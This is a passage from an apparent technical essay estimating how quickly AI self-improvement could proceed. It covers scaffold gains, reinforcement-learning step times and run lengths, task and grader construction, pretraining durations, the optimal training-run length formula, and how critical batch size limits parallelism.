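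Training can also make a scaffold unnecessary. Tian and colleagues trained their models on successful attempts made with the evolved scaffold, then tested them with and without it. Before training, the larger model, with 9 billion weights, scored 0.323 with the original scaffold and 0.442 with the evolved one. After training, it scored 0.454 with the original and 0.449 with the evolved one, so it had absorbed the whole gain. The smaller model still benefited from the evolved scaffold after training. *DarwinX* calls scaffold changes that a model has absorbed "dead weight", though the model keeps the gain.

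Training cannot move some scaffold gains into the model's weights. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Tian and colleagues' search improved the score by 0.09, mainly by showing the model the last two pages instead of one. Training the model on its attempts at these tasks added nothing to that gain, presumably because it cannot supply information missing from the model's input.

Better models may also be better at improving scaffolds. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) had models rewrite their own scaffolds for five kinds of task, and the stronger model in each family gained more. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. It deleted so much of its history that it lost track of users' requests, which made its runs longer. It then wrongly treated the long runs as pointless repetition and deleted even more.

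New models can therefore restart a scaffold loop that has levelled off, but so far the resulting scaffold gains have mostly been modest compared with the gains from the models themselves. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash with the same plain scaffold added 52 points, while the scaffold searches for those two models added between 3 and 7. For the latest models, whose scores were already close to the maximum, the scaffold search added more than the new model did. Switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon added 2.5 points, and the scaffold search added another 5.9.

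## Reinforcement-learning runs that take weeks

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights without pretraining a new model. It starts from an existing checkpoint and improves it over hundreds or thousands of small steps. At every step the model makes a fresh set of attempts at its training tasks, and waiting for those attempts to finish can take up most of the run.

### One step of training

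A step begins with a batch of tasks. The model attempts each one several times, and a grader scores the attempts. A program can grade mathematics and code, while open-ended questions may need another language model as the grader.

The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, which describes the training of an open model with 106 billion weights, subtract the average score from each attempt's own score:

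$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. In its simplest form, the update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{i} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$ when given task $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which that probability rises fastest. Attempts that beat the average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

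Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets -0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. INTELLECT-3 made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks per step, or 4,096 attempts. After each step, the updated model starts the next batch.

### Why a step takes so long

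A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but cannot have different chips write the beginning and end of one attempt at the same time. Updating the weights is much quicker, because the whole text exists by then and the chips can process its tokens together.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, reports that a reinforcement-learning step typically took about 1,000 seconds, of which the weight update took only 125. For the model with 32 billion weights, 20 machines generated attempts while eight did the training. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining achieves 15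 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%.

Much of the waste comes from waiting for the longest attempts to finish. Attempts in *Olmo 3* averaged 14,628 tokens, but some ran to the limit of about 32,000. If every machine had to wait for the longest attempt before starting new ones, up to 54% of the generating capacity would have gone unused.

A simple formula gives the length of a run in which each step waits for the slowest attempt:

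$$T = N\left(\frac{L}{v} + u\right).$$

$N$ is the number of steps, $L$ is the length of the longest attempt in tokens, $v$ is the number of tokens the model writes per second within one attempt, and $u$ is the time for scoring and updating. Suppose the model writes 40 tokens per second and $u$ is 200 seconds. An attempt of 32,000 tokens takes 800 seconds, so a step takes 1,000 seconds. The table uses the two step counts that Ai2 reports for its larger model, 750 at first release and 2,300 after an extension.

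| Longest attempt | One step | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 17 minutes | 9 days | 27 days |
| 64,000 tokens | 30 minutes | 16 days | 48 days |
| Six hours of work with tools | 6 hours | 189 days | 580 days |

The first row is close to Ai2's actual run, which needed another 21 days on 224 chips for the last 1,550 steps, or about 1,170 seconds per step. The last row matters for self-improvement because an agent that practises AI research may have to train a small model and wait for the result within a single attempt.

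### Overlapping generation and training

Asynchronous training reduces waiting by having one group of chips generate attempts while another updates the weights. Whenever an attempt ends, a new one starts, so the generating chips don't sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. The developer can also send them new weights in the middle of an attempt, which means a single attempt can come from more than one version of the model.

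INTELLECT-3's steps took about 1,500 seconds with these mid-attempt updates and more than twice as long without them. Ai2 got up to four times as many tokens from the same machines, with no loss of accuracy. When it repeated the run for its 7-billion-weight model on improved software, the run took 6 days instead of 15, with similar results. But *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale systems finish a full batch before they update.

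The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that older attempts make training harder and less efficient. The basic update is designed for attempts by the current model, so the algorithm corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution by the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. If the old version wrote a token with probability 0.2 and the new version would write it with probability 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. These ratios become more extreme as the versions diverge, so developers cap them or drop the affected tokens.

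Senghaas and colleagues therefore discard any attempt that spans more than eight versions of the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also found that a lag of eight updates worked best among the limits they tried. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a strict age limit may remove hard problems more often than easy ones, because hard problems tend to need the longest attempts.

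An age limit also ties the length of a run to the length of its tasks. If an attempt takes six hours and may span at most eight updates, the updates must be at least 45 minutes apart, so 750 of them take 23 days, far less than 189 days. If attempts last a full day, the same run takes 94 days. The run also needs eight batches of attempts in progress at once, or nearly 33,000 attempts at INTELLECT-3's batch size.

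Eight is a practical setting, and better methods may allow a higher one. *DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the model generating at the same time, so long attempts don't have to delay the newer versions. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses each set of attempts for 7 to 19 updates. Training its small model took only 461 updates in total, at learning rates 10 to 20 times the usual. It is unclear whether such heavy reuse works for much larger models.

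### How long published runs last

Many runs finish well within a week. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* and *Correctness vs Efficiency*, all from 2026, report how long their runs took.

| Source | Weights | Chips | Length of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | 4 and 9 billion | 6 | 20 to 24 hours |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 7 and 8 billion | 4 | 60 to 72 hours |
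| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 256 | 16 to 44 hours |
| *Olmo 3*, smaller model | 7 billion | 72 | 15 days, later 6 |
| Ai2, extension of the larger model's run | 32 billion | 224 | 21 days |

Developers train for several weeks because the model keeps improving, but they could stop after two days with a smaller gain. The full cycle also includes more than the final reinforcement-learning run. INTELLECT-3 took two months on 512 chips, including fine-tuning, a series of trial runs and the final run.

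The largest laboratories work on a larger scale than these developers, who publish their methods. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning computation between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar one between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. More computation doesn't necessarily make a run longer, because the laboratory may also use more chips. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), which would take a little over eight days on 500 chips.

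### What the fitted ceiling means

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long run from its early stages. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The average success rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens. The model has made half of its possible gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98.5% at eight times. The last of these doublings adds less than 5% of the total gain.

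For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. The best method had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, so with unlimited computation the model should solve about 61% of the held-out problems per attempt. Repeated runs put the error in this ceiling at about 0.02.

That ceiling holds for one starting model, one set of training problems and one method, and Khatri and colleagues raised it by changing details of the method. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a different formula for the weight update and dropping problems the model had already mastered each raised it considerably too. The effects of these changes overlap, however. Once they had combined all the changes, undoing any one usually made little difference to the ceiling and mainly slowed progress towards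 it.

Other changes improve the final result but make the loop slower. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Larger batches had the same effect. The clearest gain came from starting with a larger model, which surpassed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, but a larger model has to be pretrained first.

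The gains may not always flatten in this way. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but a model that has reached the ceiling on one set of problems may still learn from harder ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, both fitted almost equally well. When the researchers continued to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. According to the paper, Meta has reported steady gains per doubling for the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

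For the speed of self-improvement, the difference between the two formulas is smaller than it seems, because progress slows down even under the formula with no ceiling. Suppose every doubling of compute adds three points and the number of chips stays the same. If the model gains three points during the second week, it gains the next three by the end of week four and another three by the end of week eight.

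The largest open runs stopped while their models were still improving. Ai2 ended its extended run at 2,300 steps because it lacked the compute to continue, and INTELLECT-3's test scores were still rising when its run ended.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, pretraining limits what any number of these runs can achieve. Cheng and colleagues review the dispute over whether it does only that. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given many. This suggests that training made existing abilities more reliable and that the models lost some rarely used ones.

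Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with *ProRL*, a much longer run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Afterward, the model solved more problems, even when allowed many attempts. Wen and colleagues (2026) questioned the measurement, because a model that makes many attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The comparison can change if only attempts with correct reasoning count.

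In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. They trained two base models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, success at the first attempt rose while coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both increased. One model's first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its coverage from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

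The researchers also compared the methods one model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence for new abilities, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

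Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, training can widen or narrow coverage just by making existing methods more or less likely. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly succeed within 1,024. The base model could already solve the problem in principle, but if each attempt takes an agent an hour, training cuts the work from a year or more to a few days.

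An essay published by Epoch AI goes further and argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra inference compute would have made possible. It also says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning.

The base model still matters a lot, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.16%. With a batch of 256 such tasks, only about one task every two or three steps would have a success to learn from. Easier versions of the task or a grader that gives partial credit can help, but somebody has to make them.

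### Building tasks and graders

A model also needs harder problems as it improves, because a problem it always solves no longer teaches it anything. Ai2 had its smaller model try each candidate problem eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. For many programming problems, Ai2 also had to generate test cases with a language model, run them against a sample solution and discard those that failed. The final collection for its reasoning models had about 105,000 tasks.

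For agents, a task also needs an environment, the software where the agent acts and a grader checks the result. INTELLECT-3's programming agents worked in copies of more than 20,000 prepared software projects. SemiAnalysis, a publication on the chip and AI industries, says that a website copied for training costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

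Spending more money does not remove the delay if the work depends on scarce experts. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds environments for leading AI developers, says expertise is the main constraint. To design tasks about attacking AI systems, his company needs people who specialize in such attacks, and few people do. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

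Poor tasks waste computing time as well. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one task costs $480 in compute per run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Over five runs that comes to $2,400, and the company argues that this justifies spending heavily on good tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but at these costs a laboratory might still have reason to wait for better ones.

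AI systems can quickly build some training tasks themselves. For *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generating environments and tasks took about 3,500 GPU-hours, which would take about 14 hours on 256 chips, and $2,800 in fees for commercial models. The training experiments in the original version of the study took about 48,000 GPU-hours. Generating tasks with AI works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

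Two people quoted by Transformer disagree about how far it will go. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI systems to learn AI research mostly from digital environments and synthetic data, and companies to pay for whatever else is needed. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary skill, such as judging which research directions are promising or running huge computing clusters, exists only in people's heads. He thinks recording it would take months or years.

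The disagreement matters most for the parts of AI research that people still do best, such as choosing problems. Nobody can grade a choice of research problem by running a few test cases, and the outcome may take weeks to appear. A laboratory can prepare some of the material for such tasks during an earlier run, but it can't score the attempts until the outcomes are known.

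## How long pretraining takes and why developers choose that length

Reinforcement learning can achieve more when it starts from a better base model, but producing one takes several stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for a model with 375 billion weights.

### From data to a base model

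The developers first collected web pages, code and scientific papers for training data, filtered them, and used language models to produce about 10 trillion more tokens. They then trained small models to settle choices that would be too expensive to test at full size. For example, they had planned to process about 67 million tokens per step, but halved that because smaller batches mostly worked better in the trials.

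The main run took 450,000 steps and covered 15.1 trillion tokens. Each step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. The length of the run is

$$T = Ns + R,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $s$ is the time per step, and $R$ is the time lost to failures, including the time spent repeating lost steps. If each step took ten seconds, 450,000 steps would take 52 days without any interruptions.

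The model then trained for 57,000 more steps on longer and more carefully chosen documents, a stage called mid-training. Post-training took another 13.3 days, not counting the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran tests or waited for chips.

Failures make pretraining take longer. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so most interruptions erased little work. But 40 times during the main run they had to go back further, once by 4,217 steps, usually because the model's error had jumped. Restarting doesn't always help, because the same problem can recur. At one point the system restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and training got past the problem only when it resumed from an earlier one.

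Hardware failures also interrupt pretraining. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. On the much smaller cluster that Lablup studied, median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. A 100,000-chip cluster could hardly make progress if every failure stopped it for that long, so the largest runs need much faster recovery.

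OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips and gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such supervision could shorten the time a failed run spends waiting for an engineer.

### Documented durations

Some developers of open models publish how long pretraining took. Recent examples include *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes the model Steerling-8B. Arcee AI gave the duration for Trinity Large, its model with 400 billion weights, in an interview published in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

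| Model | Chips | Length of pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | 89 days | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 512, then 1,024 H100 | 47 days, including mid-training | *Olmo 3* |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300 | 33 days | VentureBeat |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100 | About 23 days | *EngGPT2* |
| Steerling-8B (2026) | 320 A100 | About 21 days | *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* |

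The whole cycle takes longer than these figures suggest. Ai2 took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of its finished reasoning model, using a recipe it had already worked out. New research ideas would have added substantially to the time. Trinity Large's 33 days were part of a six-month programme that produced four models, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. He thinks some of the network's design changes probably came from failed runs.

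Developers seldom publish how long they pretrained their 2026 models, especially the most advanced ones. The number of chips OpenAI used for Astra does not show how long the run lasted. Open releases often omit this information too. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases, and only two met the full criterion for disclosing how long development took. Estimates of how long the best current models take to pretrain therefore rest mostly on older runs.

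### How run lengths have changed

Epoch AI has measured how quickly training runs have grown longer for two groups of models. Among notable models of all kinds, including systems for images, games and biology, runs have become about 1.2 times longer each year since 2010, a rate that doubles their length in just under four years. Among frontier language models, runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which doubles their length in about two years. This second trend is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out.

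The largest runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's table of run lengths contains six models that used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. They came out between March 2023 and February 2025, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train. If run length had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days. It took 90, although it used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. The sample is small and some of the figures are estimates, but these developers evidently got their extra computation from more and faster chips, not longer runs.

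### The longest run worth doing

A longer run gives a model more training, but it also commits the developer to the chips and methods available at the start. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out where the balance lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model by a deadline $T$. Computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate $g$, so chips bought at time $S$ deliver $H_0e^{gS}$ units of computation per dollar per year. A run from $S$ to $T$ then yields

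$$F(S) = H_0e^{gS}(T-S).$$

Starting later raises the first factor and shrinks the second. To find the best starting time, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H_0e^{gS}\big[g(T-S)-1\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T-S = \frac{1}{g}.$$

The best length is therefore $1/g$, whatever the deadline or budget. If a run is longer than that, starting slightly later gains more from better inputs than it loses in training time. If it is shorter, the developer should have started earlier.

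Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips because they get more out of each unit of computation, so their growth rate adds to the hardware rate. The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so tripling every year gives $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

| What improves | $g$ per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, and algorithms 1.7 times a year | 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822 | 15 months |
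| Hardware, and algorithms 3 times a year | 0.281 + 1.099 = 1.380 | 9 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms that double every month | 0.281 + 8.318 = 8.599 | 6 weeks |

The 1.7-fold rate comes from an older measurement, mostly from image recognition, that found a 44-fold gain over seven years. The threefold rate is Epoch AI's later estimate. Combined with a slightly faster hardware trend, it gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs kept getting 1.4 times longer every year, they would reach that limit around 2027.

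The last row, which is not from Epoch AI, applies the same formula to a hypothetical burst of software progress like one that self-improvement might cause. In that case, a laboratory would do better with six-week runs than with nine-month ones. On the same chips, the shorter run performs only about a sixth as many operations. But to finish on the same date, it starts more than seven months later, when the algorithms are over a hundred times as efficient. The best run length therefore gets shorter as progress speeds up.

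This reasoning assumes that software progress continues while the laboratory waits to start a run. If progress depends on each new model helping to find the next improvements, waiting would slow the very progress the laboratory is waiting for.

A run can also differ considerably from the best length and still achieve much of the best possible result. By the same deadline, a run of length $L$ achieves a share $gL\,e^{1-gL}$ of that result. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a three-month run gets about 58% of the effective computation of a nine-month run, and the laboratory can use its chips for something else for the other six months. That may be one reason why actual runs are so much shorter than the limit.

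Sevilla and colleagues find that waiting becomes more attractive if budgets also grow over time, and their 2022 growth rates then give a best length of 6.5 months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, growing budgets are no longer a reason to wait, and the best length rises to 10.2 months. A developer who rents chips should start as late as possible and use a huge number of them for a short time, though adding chips can shorten a run only so far.

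### Whether developers actually choose this way

A published comparison of the formula with 95 past training runs found little sign that developers follow it. The runs used chips that were on average about two and a half years old, and longer runs did not use noticeably less cost-effective chips. New chips also come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Since a company can keep using its chips after a run ends, the cost of buying them shouldn't be counted against that run alone.

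These are good objections to the formula as a description of how developers decide. They weaken it less as an upper limit, because they mostly concern hardware, which contributes the smaller part of $g$. Without any hardware progress, the limit with threefold algorithmic progress rises only from about 9 months to 11. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, removing hardware progress would raise the limit by less than two days.

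The software part of the formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that a developer fixes the method at the start, when some improvements can be added midway. The K2-Horizon team changed the mix of training data almost halfway through the main run and continued from the existing weights. The more a developer can change during a run, the less it gains by waiting to start, and the longer a run can sensibly be.

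Past run lengths don't settle the matter. The longest language-model run in Epoch AI's table is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Two game-playing systems trained for longer, DreamerV3 for 272 days and OpenAI Five for 296 days (nearly ten months). OpenAI Five's run exceeds the 6.5-month and nine-month limits but not those of 10.2 months or more. Most other runs are far shorter than all of these limits, which is consistent with the limits but could also be because developers stopped early for some other reason.

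Competition is a likely reason for keeping runs short. Arcee's chief technology officer told VentureBeat that the previous generation of chips could also have handled Trinity Large's pretraining, but that the run would probably have lasted up to three months, and newer models would have overtaken it by the end. Developers probably compare what they would gain from further training with what they would lose by releasing later. This comparison also favours shorter runs when progress is fast, even if nobody calculates $1/g$.

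### Why new models appear every few weeks

Developers release new models much more often than these run lengths suggest, partly because one base model can support several releases. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 in December. The Olmo 3.1 reasoning model used the same base model, and its gains came from the three-week extension of its reinforcement-learning run. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists four versions of Trinity Large: two base models saved at different points in pretraining and two models with different amounts of post-training.

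Developers also train several base models at once. According to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, the company released two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, while Trinity Large was training for a planned release in January 2026. Each model needed its own pretraining, but the smaller two were not earlier generations of Trinity Large.

Release dates alone are less informative for the leading companies. GPT-6 Astra appeared on September 3, 2026. OpenAI (2026) added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's safety documentation on September 22, and a week later added a set of always-on agents called dots. The agents run on Astra, so they needed no new base model. Astra probably has a new base model, since OpenAI described it as the product of its largest training run, though that phrase could also cover reinforcement learning.

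Sol and Luna could be further versions of Astra's base model or have their own base models. Every pretraining run in the table of durations took longer than the 19 days between the two dates, even the run for the small Steerling-8B. If Sol and Luna have new base models, OpenAI probably began pretraining them before it released Astra.

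## How far more chips can shorten a training run

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Extra chips can still shorten the run, either by processing more data in each step, so that the model needs fewer steps, or by dividing the work within a step, so that each step finishes sooner.

### Larger batches and fewer steps

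In each step, the training algorithm uses a batch of data to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's errors fastest. Because a batch is only a sample of the training data, its gradient is noisy. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, so the algorithm can safely make a larger change to the weights.

Different chips can process different parts of a batch at the same time, so with twice as many chips, a developer can double the batch without making each step longer. While the gradient estimate is still very noisy, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger batch saves few steps, because the gradient changes whenever the weights do and has to be computed again with the new weights.

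Researchers at OpenAI proposed a formula for this trade-off in 2018. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, give it as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1,$$

where $S$ is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen level of error and $E$ is the amount of data it processes on the way. $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps it would need with an unlimited batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the amount of data it would need with a very small one. Their ratio, $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, is the critical batch size. Since the batch size $B$ equals $E/S$, the formula also gives each quantity separately:

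$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

For a given model, the total computation is proportional to the data it processes. The table assumes a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so the time per step stays the same.

| Batch size | Steps | Data | Speed compared with the critical batch | Computation compared with the critical batch |
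|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac14 B_{\text{crit}}$ | $5\,S_{\min}$ | $1.25\,E_{\min}$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $B_{\text{crit}}$ | $2\,S_{\min}$ | $2\,E_{\min}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $4 B_{\text{crit}}$ | $1.25\,S_{\min}$ | $5\,E_{\min}$ | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| $16 B_{\text{crit}}$ | $1.06\,S_{\min}$ | $17\,E_{\min}$ | 1.9 | 8.5 |

Training at four times the critical batch size is 1.6 times as fast as training at the critical batch size, but takes 2.5 times as much computation. A run that takes 90 days at the critical batch size would take 56 days on four times as many chips and 48 days on sixteen times as many. No batch size would get it below 45 days.

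### How the critical batch size grows

Larger models usually train on more data. If the critical batch size never changed, ten times the data would require ten times the steps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) measured how the critical batch size changes by training models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights at many batch sizes and counting the steps needed at each batch size to reach the same error.

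They use a stricter definition than the formula's. Their critical batch is the largest one for which the number of steps is at most 20% higher than if doubling the batch always halved the steps. By the formula, this is roughly a fifth of $B_{\text{crit}}$. When they increased the data in proportion to the size of the model, they found

$$B^* = 93.2\,N^{0.47},$$

where $B^*$ is their critical batch size in sequences of 512 tokens and $N$ is the number of weights in millions. Making both the model and its data ten times larger therefore raises the critical batch about threefold, since $10^{0.47}\approx 2.95$. The run then needs $10/2.95$, or about 3.4, times as many steps.

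Almost all of this growth comes from the extra data. When the amount of data stayed fixed, the exponent was 0.087, so a model ten times larger had a critical batch only 22% larger. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a different formula and also finds that the relation between batch size and steps depends mostly on the data.

The measurement comes from small models, but it roughly agrees with a much larger run. Extrapolated to K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens, it gives a critical batch size of about 27 million tokens, and the K2-Horizon team settled on about 34 million after trials. The agreement may be luck, because K2-Horizon used about 600 times as much data as the largest run behind the fit.

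The critical batch also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it with a method they call branched training. They made several copies of a checkpoint and continued training each with a different batch size, adjusting the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) to match. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch that had not noticeably raised the model's error.

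In models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. One explanation for the early rise is that an untrained model's mistakes are so obvious that a few examples show how to correct them, but as the model improves, its remaining errors are subtler and take more data to correct.

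A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice during a run of the smaller model. That run reached a slightly lower error than the original with 43% fewer steps, which would make training about 1.75 times as fast if each step took no longer. Increasing the batch size during pretraining is routine, according to *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), so many runs may already have some of this gain.

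It is unclear how to reconcile the levelling-off with the growth that Zhang and colleagues found. The critical batch averaged over a whole run would keep rising for a while after the critical batch at each moment had stopped growing, because the early steps, when it was smaller, would make up a shrinking share of the run. The test may also have missed later growth, because a large batch might need more than 2 billion tokens to catch up. If the critical batch does stop growing, then for very long runs, ten times the data would require ten times the steps, not 3.4 times.

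*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the length of training, measured in steps and adjusted for the learning rate, determines a model's error, and that more data helps mainly because it usually means more steps. If this is correct, enlarging the batch to save steps could reduce quality more than the amount of data suggests, which would further limit the use of large batches. The argument rests on theory and a fit to published training runs, so it needs a direct test.

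### A learning-rate schedule that breaks the formula

In many recent runs, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that the 2018 formula fails during the constant stage. According to the formula, reaching a given error with a larger batch always takes more data. In their experiments, larger batches needed more data early on but less later.

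They replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the chosen error, and an optimal batch size, which reaches that error with the least data. Both grow as training reduces the error.

A likely reason is that small batches make the updates to the weights noisier. If the learning rate never falls, this noise may cause the error to level off higher than it would with a larger batch. Lowering the learning rate at the end of the run also reduces the noise, but the experiments cover only the stage before that. In the runs used to fit their new formula, Zhou and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every batch size from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, whereas Merrill and colleagues raised the rate for larger batches. A rate that suits large batches may be too high for small ones, so the crossing may partly result from using one rate for all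 batch sizes.

The result is still a good reason not to plan a modern run with the old formula alone, but it does not make training less serial. The replacement formula also has a minimum number of steps, and the data needed grows without limit as a run approaches that minimum.

### Dividing the work within a step

Chips can also share the work on each part of the batch. Several chips can split the calculation for a single layer of the network, or each chip can hold different layers. Some models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which can be stored on different chips.

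Placing layers on different chips works like an assembly line. A piece of text still has to pass through the layers in order, so developers cut the batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With $p$ stages and $m$ pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for a share

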